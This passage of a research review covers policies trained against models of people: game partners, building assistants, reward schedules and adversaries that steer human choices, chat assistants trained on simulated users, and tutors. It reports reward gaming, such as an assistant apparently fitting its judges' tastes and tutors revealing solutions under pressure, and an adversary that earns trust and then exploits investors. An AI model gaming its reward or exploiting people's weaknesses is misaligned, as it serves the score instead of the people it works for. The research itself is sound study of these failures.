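|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning (average of four versions) | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 from a description of the conventions | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Network trained in self-play and guided by a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Off-belief learning scores 1.5 points higher than the program when paired with the proxies, but the program scores 15 points higher when paired with the bot. A designer with only one of these human models would not know that the choice between the two policies depended on which one they used. The guided network is the safer choice because it does well with both. Its human knowledge came from a written description of the conventions, which the language model turned into a program, so no one had to clone any players. But no people took part in these tests,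 and Chirra and colleagues caution against treating the scores as evidence of effective real-world coordination with people.

### A building assistant tested with people

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested their policy with real participants as well as human models. In their version of the building game *Minecraft*, only the person sees the plan of the house, so the assistant has to infer what to build from the person's actions. It learns to predict the plan and the person's next action, and uses these predictions to search ahead.

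The researchers compared eight human models. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to build as well as possible. Three were clones, trained on all or part of 18 games played by five people. The other three combined a clone with a search for actions that earn reward, favouring those to which the clone gave a high probability. Like the second stage of training for the Hanabi proxies, this is meant to make a clone more competent without losing its human habits.

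After ten minutes of building alone, people had completed 80% of a house. The two reward-seeking models had finished the house, the clone trained on all 18 games had completed 41%, and the same clone with search had completed 75%. Adding search made the clone only slightly worse at predicting people's actions, raising its error (cross-entropy) from 1.89 to 1.98. The reward-seeking models were much less accurate, with errors of 6.85 and 12.23.

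Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with reward-seeking models did worst, and those trained with a clone plus search did best overall. With the human model chosen for the main experiments, the finished assistant reduced the number of blocks the simulated person placed or broke by 27%, from 245 to 179. A rival assistant, which learned to imitate an expert human helper, reduced it by only four.

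Sixteen people then built a house alone, with each of these two assistants, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. On average, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The new assistant therefore ranked above the imitating one both in simulation and with people, although the imitating assistant was a weak baseline because it had only nine games of expert help to learn from.

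The participants did not try assistants trained with the other human models, so the evidence for adding search to the clone comes from simulation. Several of the test models were trained on data from the same five people as the model under test.

The task may have helped the assistant succeed with so little human data. A person can finish the house without help and can remove a wrong block in one action. The assistant also learned from these corrections, and after someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others itself. Hanabi players can't take back a card, so a similar misunderstanding can make the team lose the game.

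## Reward schedules designed to steer individual choices

In the building game and in *Hanabi*, the policy was optimised for the same goal the person had. Researchers have also designed policies that push people towards a choice that is no better for them than the alternative. These policies need an accurate human model as much as helpful policies do.

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced the *Choice Engineering Competition*, a contest for such policies. A participant makes 100 choices between two options. After each choice, the participant learns whether it earned a reward of one cent, but not what the other option would have paid. A *reward schedule* sets the trials on which each option pays, and must assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so neither is better overall. The designer wants participants to choose one option, the target, as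 often as possible. A schedule's score is its *bias*, the percentage of choices that go to the target. A schedule with no effect would score 50%.

Because the budgets are equal, the designer controls only the timing. A designer relying on first impressions might put the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end. Dan and Loewenstein call this kind of design, based on psychological principles, *choice architecture*. In *choice engineering*, the designer instead uses a quantitative model of learning to search the roughly 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules for the one with the highest predicted bias. The competition had one track for schedules fixed in advance and another for programs that placed each reward in response to the participant's earlier choices. According to *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)*, the organisers released data on more than 500 earlier players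 to help teams fit their models, and 400 of those players had schedules that met the rules.

### Which schedules won

Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein tried three fixed schedules on a simulated agent that used *Q-learning*, a version of the simple learning model described earlier in which the agent more often chooses the option with the higher estimated value. They had optimised one schedule for Q-learning and another for CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration), a model that combines several tendencies in repeated choice. The third schedule relied on first impressions.

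The order was different in the competition, which tested more than 3,000 people. The schedule based on CATIE won, ahead of those based on Q-learning and on intuition, according to Hebrew University's press release *Beyond intuition* (2025).

| Basis of the fixed schedule | Bias with the simulated Q-learning agent | Bias with people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological principles | 55% | About 64% for a leading entry |
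| Q-learning | 64% | Lower than for CATIE |
| CATIE | 53% | About 65% |

The two columns compare approaches rather than identical schedules, because the teams submitted their own designs. The 65% figure is estimated from the leads that two adaptive schedules had over the best fixed one.

The change of order doesn't show that simulation is useless. The researchers had optimised one schedule for the Q-learning agent, so it was bound to do best in simulations with that agent, and the CATIE schedule would presumably have done best with a CATIE agent. If every schedule does best on the model it was optimised for, simulation can't show which model to trust.

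*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concludes that choice engineering was the most successful approach. Its lead among fixed schedules was small. In *Behind RaCaS*, a rival team reports that its best fixed schedule, designed by intuition, drew about 64% of choices and did not differ significantly from the winner. According to the press release, CATIE significantly outperformed intuition, which could still be true of the intuitive schedules as a group.

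The same team won outright with an adaptive schedule called RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), which Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. It first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth. If the participant tries the other option, the pattern stops until they return to the target. RaCaS places most of the other option's rewards on trials when the participant is likely to choose the target, and leaves the rest for the end. Two nearly identical versions averaged 69.8% with 262 people, more than any other entry.

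Shani-Narkiss's team got the idea while testing its fixed schedules on colleagues, who kept remarking that they had worked out the logic. A model that learns only from rewards has no term for the pleasure of finding a pattern, so a search against that model would not favour a schedule for having one. The team therefore suggests that such models may be incomplete.

The result is weaker evidence for an attraction to patterns than it seems, because RaCaS also adapted to each participant. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, adapting raised the bias of the Q-learning schedule from 64% to 70%, a gain about as large as RaCaS's lead over the best fixed schedule. Hiding the other option's rewards may also explain much of the result. Testing a version of RaCaS that hid rewards in the same way but rewarded the target at irregular intervals would help to separate these explanations.

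### Judging a model by what it can achieve

Dan and Loewenstein proposed the competition partly as a new way to compare models of behaviour. Researchers usually judge a model by how well it explains existing data. This means deciding how heavily to penalise complex models, which can fit almost anything. They also usually test models in a narrow range of conditions. In the competition, researchers can compare a model with two parameters directly to one with two million by measuring how far each model's schedules move people's choices.

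Steering people's choices with a reward schedule is a harder test of a model than predicting those choices, because the model has to be right about how people respond to rewards. Suppose that people repeat their last choice 80% of the time, whatever the rewards. A model that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time, but it can't help a designer choose a schedule because it gives the same forecast for all of them.

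A prediction test also usually gives the model the person's real history before each choice, as in the sharing game, whereas the designer of a fixed schedule has to forecast all 100 choices before the first one. The schedule with the highest forecast also tends to be one whose effect the model has overestimated.

The test has weaknesses. Each entry combines a model, its fitted parameters and a search method, so a good model may lose because its team searched badly. A model that is accurate only in the few situations its schedule creates may also win. The test can't separate models whose schedules do about equally well. RaCaS also shows that a designer can steer people effectively without a quantitative model. The choice of 25 rewards per option came from simulations, which suggested that this number would give the best chance of identifying the right model. It may not be the best number if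 people differ from all the simulated models.

### An adversary trained on a network

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used the same choice task without assuming a theory of how people learn. They trained a recurrent neural network, which has a memory of earlier trials, to predict the next choice of 484 people in Dan and Loewenstein's data. They then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second one, the *adversary*, to place rewards so that the first network would choose the target.

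The adversary observed participants only through the first network's memory. As a new participant played, that network updated its memory with the participant's choices and rewards, and the adversary used the memory to decide where to put the next rewards. The policy therefore depended on the human model during the test as well as during training.

The adversary produced a bias of 76.4% with the network and 70% with 157 new people, a gap of 6.4 points. A schedule with no effect should produce a bias of 50%, so the simulated gain was 26.4 points and the real gain was 20, about three-quarters as large. The researchers had no second schedule for comparison, so this experiment doesn't show whether the adversary was better than a simple rule. RaCaS, which needed no training, reached almost the same figure in a separate sample.

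Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the test may have differed from those in the training data. The way they selected the adversary may also have contributed to the gap. They trained adversaries with 18 combinations of settings, saved each at nine points in training, and kept the one with the highest simulated bias. They estimated each bias from 2,000 simulated games, so chance variation between games probably mattered little, but more games could not have removed errors in the network itself.

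The researchers also tested the method on simulated agents whose learning algorithm they knew. They trained a network to imitate the choices of 1,000 Q-learning agents, then trained an adversary against that network. The adversary scored 73.8% against the network and 73.4% against actual Q-learning agents, so the gap almost disappeared. A learned model can therefore be accurate enough to optimise against when the behaviour is simple and there is plenty of data.

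Each adversary was much less effective when used on the other's target. The one trained for people produced a bias of 55.2% with Q-learning agents, and the one trained for Q-learning agents produced a bias of 58.1% with the network fitted to people. Both would have seemed very effective if tested only with the model they were trained on.

Simulated games show some of the adversary's tactics. It rewards the target several times at the start, then less often, which saves rewards without much loss of the player's interest. Once the player has settled on the target, the adversary uses up the other option's rewards on trials when the player is unlikely to choose that option. If the player switches, the adversary briefly rewards the target more often. Some simulated players tend to return to the target after trying the other option without reward, so the adversary places a reward on the other option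 just after they leave it. The tactic of hiding rewards is close to one that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues designed by hand.

### Two more tasks

The second experiment tested self-control. In 350 trials, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one, which appeared in 10% of trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it received no information about the participant's responses. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the model of human behaviour on data from 770 people who saw the symbols in random order. With the adversary's order, 139 new people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for a random order.

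The adversary moved the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. It couldn't put them all there, because people would probably have noticed and become more careful. The analysis left out anyone with 32 or more errors, so the result applies to people who did the task fairly well.

The third was an investment game. In each of ten rounds, a person receives 20 units and sends some to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner chooses how much to return. The adversary played the partner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the human model on 232 people whose partner returned random amounts, then trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

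The selfish adversary returned a lot at first to gain people's trust, then much less, and nothing in the last round. The fair adversary also built trust early, but later made its repayments roughly proportional to the investments. If a person sends 10 units, the adversary receives 30, and returning a third leaves both with 20. If a person sends fewer than five, the adversary ends the round with less than they do, even if it returns nothing. The fair adversary therefore had to encourage larger investments as well as divide the money.

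Both adversaries achieved their goals with new people. The selfish one, tested on 209 people, earned more than the fair one or a partner that returned random amounts. The fair one, tested on 155, left a smaller difference between its earnings and the person's than the selfish or random partner did. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

### Successful transfer is not benefit

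The same human model helped one adversary to exploit investors and the other to treat them fairly. A small gap between the simulated and real scores shows that the model predicted a policy's effect, whether or not that effect was good for people. If a policy exploits a weakness in the model and people share that weakness, a test with real participants will confirm the simulated score.

The winnings under RaCaS show how this can happen without anyone noticing. A participant finds 25 of the 50 rewards on average by choosing at random, and exactly 25 by always choosing the target. The RaCaS participants tried to earn as much as they could, yet their average did not differ significantly from 25. Those who chose the target 40–60% of the time earned an average of 28 rewards, while the others earned 24.6. Under the other schedules, the corresponding averages were 30.6 and 28.6.

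Comparing people under the same schedule doesn't prove that the bias reduced their winnings, because those who explored more may have differed in other ways. But the organisers assigned people to schedules at random, and RaCaS ranked first for bias and among the lower schedules for winnings. Recording only the bias would have shown that RaCaS succeeded in steering choices, but not that winnings were low.

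The objective in the choice task gave no weight to the participants' interests, whereas the one in the shared-resource game at least measured the players' profit, which they wanted. To find out whether a policy helps people, a designer has to measure something those people want, separately from the score the policy was trained to raise.

### Why these policies carried over

The choice task is unusually favourable to transfer from simulation to people. A person has only two actions, and the adversary has only four ways to place rewards on a trial. The 484 training participants made about 48,400 choices in the same task that the new participants faced. The fixed budget also prevented the adversary from moving too far from the training data, since it could not, for example, reward the target 60 times.

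A wrong prediction also does the adversary little harm if the person soon returns to the target. With a model error of 1% at each step, the worst-case bound for compounding errors, e · T(T − 1)/2, allows a gap of 49.5 points over 100 choices. The observed gap was 6.4 points, even though a network is unlikely to predict individual people with an error as low as 1%. Most errors therefore probably did not compound.

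Few of these conditions held in *Overcooked*, where only a small number of games were recorded and the planners easily got stuck. Plentiful data is not enough either, since the clones in *Hanabi* learned from far more games and still often lost. In a conversation, an assistant can write an almost unlimited number of replies, so optimisation has many more ways to reach situations the training data does not cover.

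Dezfouli and colleagues recognised the risk of distribution shift, since their human model had learned from people who faced no adversary. They kept the networks small, with three to ten memory units, to reduce this risk. None of the experiments varied the length of the task, the number of actions and the amount of data separately, so it isn't clear which of these matters most.

A model's weaknesses can also carry over only partly to people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, small image changes that misled neural networks also influenced how people classified the images, but far less.

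## Assistants trained on simulated users

Suh and colleagues trained the same chat assistant against different simulated users and had people compare the results, to measure how much the choice of human model matters.

### Changing only the simulated user

Every assistant in the main experiment began as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model with three billion parameters. During training, the simulated user had an aim that the assistant couldn't see, such as making a text more concise. After at most five exchanges, two other language models read the conversation and the aim, and each scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The reward was the average of the two scores. The assistant held five conversations from each starting point, and the algorithm made the replies in the higher-scoring ones more likely. A training run used roughly 100,000 conversations.

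The researchers changed only the simulated user. They built four versions of it from the same 14-billion-parameter model, using WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

- The *basic role-player* follows written instructions to act like a user, for example by making vague requests at first. It invents its own opening message.
- The *seeded role-player* has the same instructions, but each conversation opens with a real person's message from WildChat.
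- The *persona role-player* also starts from a real message, and its instructions vary at random, so that it may play an impatient user or a careless typist.
- The *fine-tuned user* starts from a real message too, but it learned to write the later ones by predicting what users said in about 269,000 WildChat conversations, much as UserLM did.

In the test with people, 283 participants each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with two assistants. The conversations lasted at least five turns. At each turn, participants saw the two replies side by side, chose one and continued from it. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

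The simulated score of the assistant trained against the basic role-player rose from 68.5 to 88.5. However, it won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so training may have helped a little or done a little harm. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained one (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the one trained against the basic role-player (53.4% to 61.1%).

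The fine-tuned user differs from the basic role-player in both its opening message and its later ones, and the human testers did not try an assistant that would separate these effects. Results on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from real WildChat conversations, give some indication of each. Three language models not used in training checked each reply against a list of requirements. The assistant trained with the seeded role-player beat the one trained with the basic role-player 55.2% of the time, and lost to the one trained with the fine-tuned user 60.0% of the time. This suggests that real opening messages help and that realistic later messages help more.

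The assistant's win rate against the untrained assistant on WildBench was 55.4% after training with the basic role-player, 59.9% with the seeded role-player, 61.3% with the persona role-player and 68.4% with the fine-tuned user. The order was the same when Suh and colleagues repeated the training with an even smaller assistant. This agreement matters because they trained each combination of assistant and simulated user only once, so their confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

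### Every assistant with every simulated user

Suh and colleagues also tested each trained assistant with every simulated user. They added a *held-out fine-tuned user*, trained on WildChat conversations from a different period and with different assistants. Each row below shows the assistants' scores with one simulated user, and bold marks the score of the assistant that trained with that user.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with seeded role-player | Trained with persona role-player | Trained with fine-tuned user |
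|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | **88.5** | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Seeded role-player | 63.3 | 82.9 | **86.8** | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Persona role-player | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | **83.8** | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | **82.5** |
| Held-out fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

A designer who tested each assistant only with the simulated user it was trained with would see only the bold scores. These fall from 88.5 to 82.5, and they rank the assistants in the reverse of their WildBench order. Part of the fall occurs because some simulated users are harder to satisfy, so subtracting the untrained assistant's score in the same row gives a fairer comparison. The gains are then 20.0, 23.5, 20.7 and 21.6 points, but the best assistant on WildBench still doesn't have the largest gain.

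When tested with the basic role-player, the assistant trained with it scores 88.5 and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scores 88.7. When tested with the held-out fine-tuned user, they score 73.0 and 82.8. The gain from training with the basic role-player is 20.0 points when the assistant is tested with that role-player, but only 11.9 with the held-out user. The gain from training with the fine-tuned user is 21.7 points with the held-out user, about the same as with the user the assistant was trained with.

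The last row somewhat favours the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, because the two fine-tuned users were trained with the same method on data from the same source. That assistant lacks this advantage in the first three rows but still does at least as well as the assistants trained with role-players.

Even in the last row, the assistant trained with the basic role-player scores 11.9 points above the untrained assistant, but people hardly preferred it. A likely reason is that the two judges that supplied the training reward also scored every cell. If the assistant had learned what these judges score highly, changing the simulated user would not reveal it. Participants often found this assistant's replies thorough and polished, but also stiff and full of bullet points, a style that a judge may score higher than a person would. The assistant, all the simulated users and one of the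 judges are also Qwen models, and may share some preferences.

### Training without a simulated user

Another assistant in the study was trained without a simulated user. It wrote single replies to recorded WildChat conversations, and the same judges scored each reply. On WildBench, it was level with the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, winning 49.3% of comparisons, and it beat the one trained with the persona role-player in 57.9% of comparisons.

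WildBench also tests single replies to recorded conversations, which suits this assistant. In whole conversations with the held-out fine-tuned user, this assistant scored 80.9, the one trained with the fine-tuned user scored 82.8, and the one trained with the persona role-player scored 76.8. No people tried this assistant, but these results suggest that a designer with plenty of recorded conversations may do better with no simulated user than with a role-player, and that even a good simulated user improves the assistant only modestly.

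In principle, a simulated user should help most when the benefit of a reply comes later in the conversation. If each training conversation ends after one reply, an assistant that asks a good question gets no credit for the better answer that follows.

### Larger simulators and longer conversations

Using a larger model for the simulated user helped more when that model was fine-tuned than when it role-played the user. The figures below are the percentages of WildBench requirements that the trained assistant met. The untrained assistant met 51.1%.

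| Model behind the simulated user | Persona role-player | Fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | – | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | – | 64.8 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57.5 | – |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 59.2 | – |

Using a larger role-player probably did improve the assistant, but less than using a larger fine-tuned user. Suh and colleagues conclude that scaling does not help role-players, but in direct comparisons, the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 role-player beat the one trained with the 14-billion version 53.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.7 points that just excludes a tie. The same step in size for the fine-tuned user gave 56.8%, while the step from 7 to 14 billion gave only 51.9%, which is within the noise.

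A plausible reason for the difference is that a larger fine-tuned model predicts real users' messages more accurately, while a larger role-playing model writes more fluently but not necessarily more like a person. This fits the User-Sim Index results.

Some kinds of realism also seem to matter more for training than others. Simulated users that resembled people in the length and meaning of their messages, and in when they ended a conversation, tended to produce better assistants. Resemblance in word length or capitalisation was not related to how good the assistant was. The role-players almost never ended a conversation, so an assistant trained with them ran little risk of losing its user. These results are only a first indication of which features a designer should get right, because so few simulated users were compared.

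The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user also had a larger lead over the one trained with the seeded role-player in longer conversations when the fine-tuned user was the test partner, but the lead stayed roughly constant when the seeded role-player was the partner. Errors that compound over turns could explain this pattern. It could also arise if conversations that last five turns involve harder requests than those that end after two.

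With people, the win rate of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user also tended to rise from turn to turn, but the estimates for individual turns are too uncertain to confirm a trend. The procedure may also have hidden a trend, because both assistants continued from whichever reply the participant had chosen. An assistant that wrote a poor reply therefore usually continued from the other assistant's better one.

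The participants' tasks probably made the fine-tuned user look better than it would in general, because they all involved writing. On WildBench, its advantage over the basic role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. All the data were in English. The results may also differ for larger assistants, which have less to learn about ordinary helpfulness but may be better at finding a simulated user's weaknesses.

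### CollabLLM and role-played users

An earlier project trained assistants only on role-played users and still did better with real ones. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted assistants to ask useful questions rather than answer a vague request at once. To value a possible reply, they simulate up to two further exchanges, score the resulting conversation, and average over three such continuations. A question can therefore earn a high value because of the answer it leads to. The score of a conversation is

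R = S − min(λn, 1) + I,

where S measures success at the task, n is the length of the conversation in tokens (words or parts of words), λ sets the penalty for length, and I is a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, from 0 to 1.

Most of the measured improvement was in interactivity. In simulated document editing, the version of the assistant rated most interactive raised the interactivity rating from 0.46 to 0.92, but its overlap with the target document rose only from 32.2 to 36.8 out of 100.

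Wu and colleagues then had 201 people each write a document with one assistant. People who used the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those who used the untrained one. They rated the document 9 or 10 in 56.9% of cases, compared with 39.3% for the untrained assistant. The untrained assistant did not match these results even when told to ask questions. People took longer with that version than with the trained one, and some complained that it kept asking the same things.

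This seems to contradict the 50.6% in Suh and colleagues' study, especially because they took the basic role-player's instructions from *CollabLLM* and used the same three kinds of writing task. But the studies differ in other ways.

| | Wu and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assistant | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Role-played user | GPT-4o-mini, with a full target document in the writing task | Qwen2.5-14B, with a short summary of the aim |
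| Training tasks | Documents, code and mathematics | Requests that people had made to ChatGPT |
| Reward | Task success, brevity and interactivity | Helpfulness |
| Measure with people | Ratings of one assistant, and time taken | Choice between two replies at each turn |
| Rival assistants | Untrained, with and without instructions to ask questions | Untrained, and trained with the fine-tuned user |

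The rewards may explain much of the difference. Wu and colleagues directly rewarded a behaviour that people turned out to like, and penalised long conversations. Suh and colleagues' judges scored only helpfulness, so an assistant could score well by writing fuller replies to a cooperative user.

How the studies measured success may also matter. A participant who sees a clarifying question next to a finished draft may find the draft more useful, even if the question would have led to a better document. Ratings at the end of a whole conversation better reflect the question's effect on the document.

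Some of CollabLLM's improvement may have come from imitating GPT-4o rather than from the simulated user. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o, a much stronger model, write the assistant's replies in the first training conversations. The smaller assistant learned from the highest-valued of these replies before any further training on its own conversations. Suh and colleagues' assistants, by contrast, learned only from their own replies.

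The two results are therefore compatible. Training on role-played users can produce a better assistant, but a large rise in the simulated score doesn't guarantee one. Wu and colleagues didn't train an assistant on a fine-tuned user, so their study can't show whether a more realistic user would have produced an even better assistant. To find out, researchers could train one assistant against each kind of user with the same reward Wu and colleagues used, then test both assistants on people in whole conversations.

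*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also reports good results with real users after training assistants on users played by a language model. The tasks include booking a trip to suit someone's preferences and guessing what a person is thinking of. Fixed rules largely determine the score, which leaves less room for pleasing a judge. In some tests, the trained assistants scored higher with people than with simulated users, and Qian and colleagues credit the helpful guidance that people gave. This difference doesn't show how much the training helped, since an untrained assistant might benefit from the same guidance.

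### The student who already understands

Scoring by fixed rules can't make up for a simulated user that is too easy to work with. In *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, Lin and Tomlin (2025) describe a language model playing a beginner in linear algebra. It understands any explanation at once, corrects the tutor's subtle mistakes and can prove a graduate-level theorem, so any explanation passes the check. Lin and Tomlin call this a "hole" in the simulated user and argue that a tutor trained with it will have the hole too.

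In an invented case, a tutor can answer with one line or with a worked example. Its score is the percentage of the time that the student understands, minus five points if it gives the worked example, which is longer. The simulated student understands 95% of the time after the one line and 97% after the worked example, so the scores are 95 and 92, and training would teach the tutor to give one-line answers. Real students understand 30% and 80% of the time, which would give scores of 30 and 75. Without the length penalty, the worked example would win in simulation, but by only two points, and the tutor would gain almost nothing by searching for an even better explanation.

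Lin and Tomlin find similar gaps in other simulated users. A simulated patient volunteers every symptom in its instructions, so a simulated doctor doesn't need to learn to ask about them. A simulated shopper accepts the first reasonable coffee machine because it will never have to use or clean the machine. A simulated user with perfect recall of the conversation gives an assistant no reason to keep its replies short enough for a person to follow.

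They consider it a weak remedy to tell the simulated user to withhold information or be stubborn, because every fault needs a separate rule and the designer might as well write rules for the assistant. Using a less capable model doesn't solve the problem either, since its limitations are unlike a person's. They suggest that a simulated user may not have to match people in everything, as long as it reproduces the behaviour that matters for the task.

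Their examples illustrate the flaw but don't measure how common it is. The simulated students in *HACHIMI-II* rarely made the mistakes that real students had made, which shows that the flaw is common. How much damage it does depends on the reward. A tutor rewarded whenever the student gets the right answer can also earn that reward by giving the answer away. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment with simulated students in which stronger pressure to get problems solved made the tutor reveal more solutions.

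*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) rewards a tutor for what the student can do alone afterwards. This favours teaching over giving answers, but the student is still a fixed language model without human misconceptions or limits on memory. The paper warns that a tutor may overfit to that one student's failures. *PEARL* (2026), a tutor that teaches by asking questions, also worked with simulated students it had not trained with. Its paper claims robustness only in simulated environments, which is appropriate because language models playing different students may all understand too easily.

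### Tutors tested with people

Of the 88 studies of tutors that Adak and colleagues examined, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, but only ten measured whether people learned. One of those ten tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

The closest parallel to Suh and colleagues' experiment is in chess. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate simulated student for each of 30 players, first on many players' games and then on that player's own. In positions held out from training, the simulated students chose the real player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 in the same role. The researchers then trained a chess tutor with each kind of student. Human experts rated the tutor trained with StudentSim as more accurate, better at guiding and more personal than both the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and a tutor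 trained without reinforcement learning.

The experts judged the tutor's advice, so the result doesn't show that players learned more from it. The study also doesn't rule out the problem that Lin and Tomlin describe. Yang and colleagues measure a simulated student's "guidance responsiveness" by how often it reaches the correct answer after advice, and treat a higher score as better. StudentSim scored 0.91 in chess and GPT-5.4 0.72, but a student that understood every explanation at once would score the maximum of 1. The chess data contain no record of how often the real players would have followed the advice, because a language model wrote it and a chess program supplied the correct moves.

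In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested their tutor with real students. Their policy, a *router*, reads the subject and topic and chooses one of 20 sets of teaching instructions for a language model. In simulation, a language model played motivated, mediocre and unmotivated students, and another scored the conversations on 14 features, such as whether the student showed understanding. The router scored 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the instructions a tutoring company was already using.

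In a randomised trial with 359 Dutch high-school students and 656 conversations, the router scored 0.565 and the existing instructions 0.569. Simulation had overestimated the router's score by 0.129 and the existing instructions' score by 0.078. The difference between these errors, 0.051, was slightly larger than the router's simulated advantage of 0.047, so the advantage disappeared in the trial.

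This calculation treats the router as the same policy in both tests, but the two versions were trained differently. To avoid overfitting to simulated students, Chang and colleagues gave the live version 2,000 steps of simulated training instead of 16,000, then updated it daily with data from the trial. The live version may therefore have done no better because it had less training, rather than because the simulated students were wrong.

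Other results from the trial were also inconclusive. Students went on to do exercises after 19.1% of conversations when the router used its preferred instructions, and after 19.6% with the existing instructions. The figure was 28.1% when the router chose instructions at random in proportion to its preferences, but the difference was not statistically significant. Conversations of at least five turns were about three turns shorter with the router. Chang and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency, although students may also stop early because they lose interest.

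A longer trial shows that reinforcement learning can improve a tutor for real students. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Adak et al., 2026) reports that after five months in high schools, students did better on an unaided final exam when a policy had chosen the order of their practice problems than when the order was fixed. But the policy didn't have to predict how a student would react to an explanation, so it needed a much simpler model of the student than a policy that chooses what to say.

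In the Dutch trial, the router learned in simulation to prefer analytical instructions in most subjects, but once it had data from real students it moved towards instructions that give more step-by-step support. Simulated students that follow explanations too easily would produce the initial preference, but the trial did not test whether this was the cause.

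## Checks that need no new participants

The Dutch trial used 359 students to show that a tutor's advantage in simulation did not carry over to real students. Designers can find some such failures earlier, using only recorded data and models of people. They can also train the policy in ways that make these failures less likely.

### Scoring the policy with other human models

The easiest check is to score the finished policy with human models that were not used to train it. This is most informative when those models are of a different type and learned from different people. The proxy human in *Overcooked* met neither condition. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a similar proxy for the same game in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. They warn that a policy trained with a clone can "easily exploit this metric", so they used the proxy to score only policies trained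 without human data and tested the others with people.

*Robust Evaluation Matrix* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017) turned the idea into a procedure for testing policies that decide what a student practises next. The matrix has a row for each student model and a column for each policy, and each cell holds the policy's simulated score under that model. A new policy passes only if it beats the baseline in every row.

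Doroudi's talk *Where's The Reward?* gives the figures for a program that teaches fractions. The researchers fitted a student model called G-SCOPE to earlier students' data and used it to derive a policy that adapts to each student. The baseline worked through the topics in a fixed order and then returned to them. The remaining rows come from two other student models. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing treats each skill as either learned or not, and updates the probability after every answer. Deep Knowledge Tracing is a neural network that predicts the next answer from the earlier ones. Scores are from a final test marked out of 16.

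| | Baseline | Adaptive policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-SCOPE | 5.9 | 9.1 | +3.2 |
| Bayesian Knowledge Tracing | 6.5 | 7.0 | +0.5 |
| Deep Knowledge Tracing | 9.9 | 8.6 | −1.3 |
| Real students | 5.5 | 4.9 | −0.6 |

With G-SCOPE alone, the adaptive policy looked much better than the baseline, but there was no significant difference with real students. The gap between simulated and real results was 4.2 points for the adaptive policy and 0.4 for the baseline, so the difference in gaps (3.8) was larger than the simulated gain (3.2). The other two rows of the matrix would have given the researchers reason for doubt, since one shows a small gain and the other a loss. But they developed the matrix because this experiment had failed, so the case shows only that the method can explain a failure afterwards.

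The designer has to compare policies within each row. Deep Knowledge Tracing overestimated both scores by about four points, but it was the only model that ranked the two policies in the same order as the students' average scores. Comparing each policy's lowest score across rows would have hidden this. The adaptive policy looks safer because its lowest score is 7.0 and the baseline's is 5.9, but its lowest difference from the baseline within a row is −1.3.

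The researchers then used the matrix to find a simple policy that gave students the quickest problems first and skipped any that tested only skills they had already mastered. The student models predicted gains of between 0.31 and 2.23 points over the baseline. These gains did not appear in an experiment with 220 pupils, where the new policy averaged 7.97 and the baseline 8.12.

Doroudi says the models had not captured well how the new students differed from those in the earlier data, or how the time each problem took depended on when a student met it. All the models drew these times from past records, in which students had usually reached the quick problems after a lot of practice. When the new policy put those problems first, students took much longer on them. This is an example of distribution shift. Agreement between the rows did not reveal it because every row contained the same assumption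 about times.

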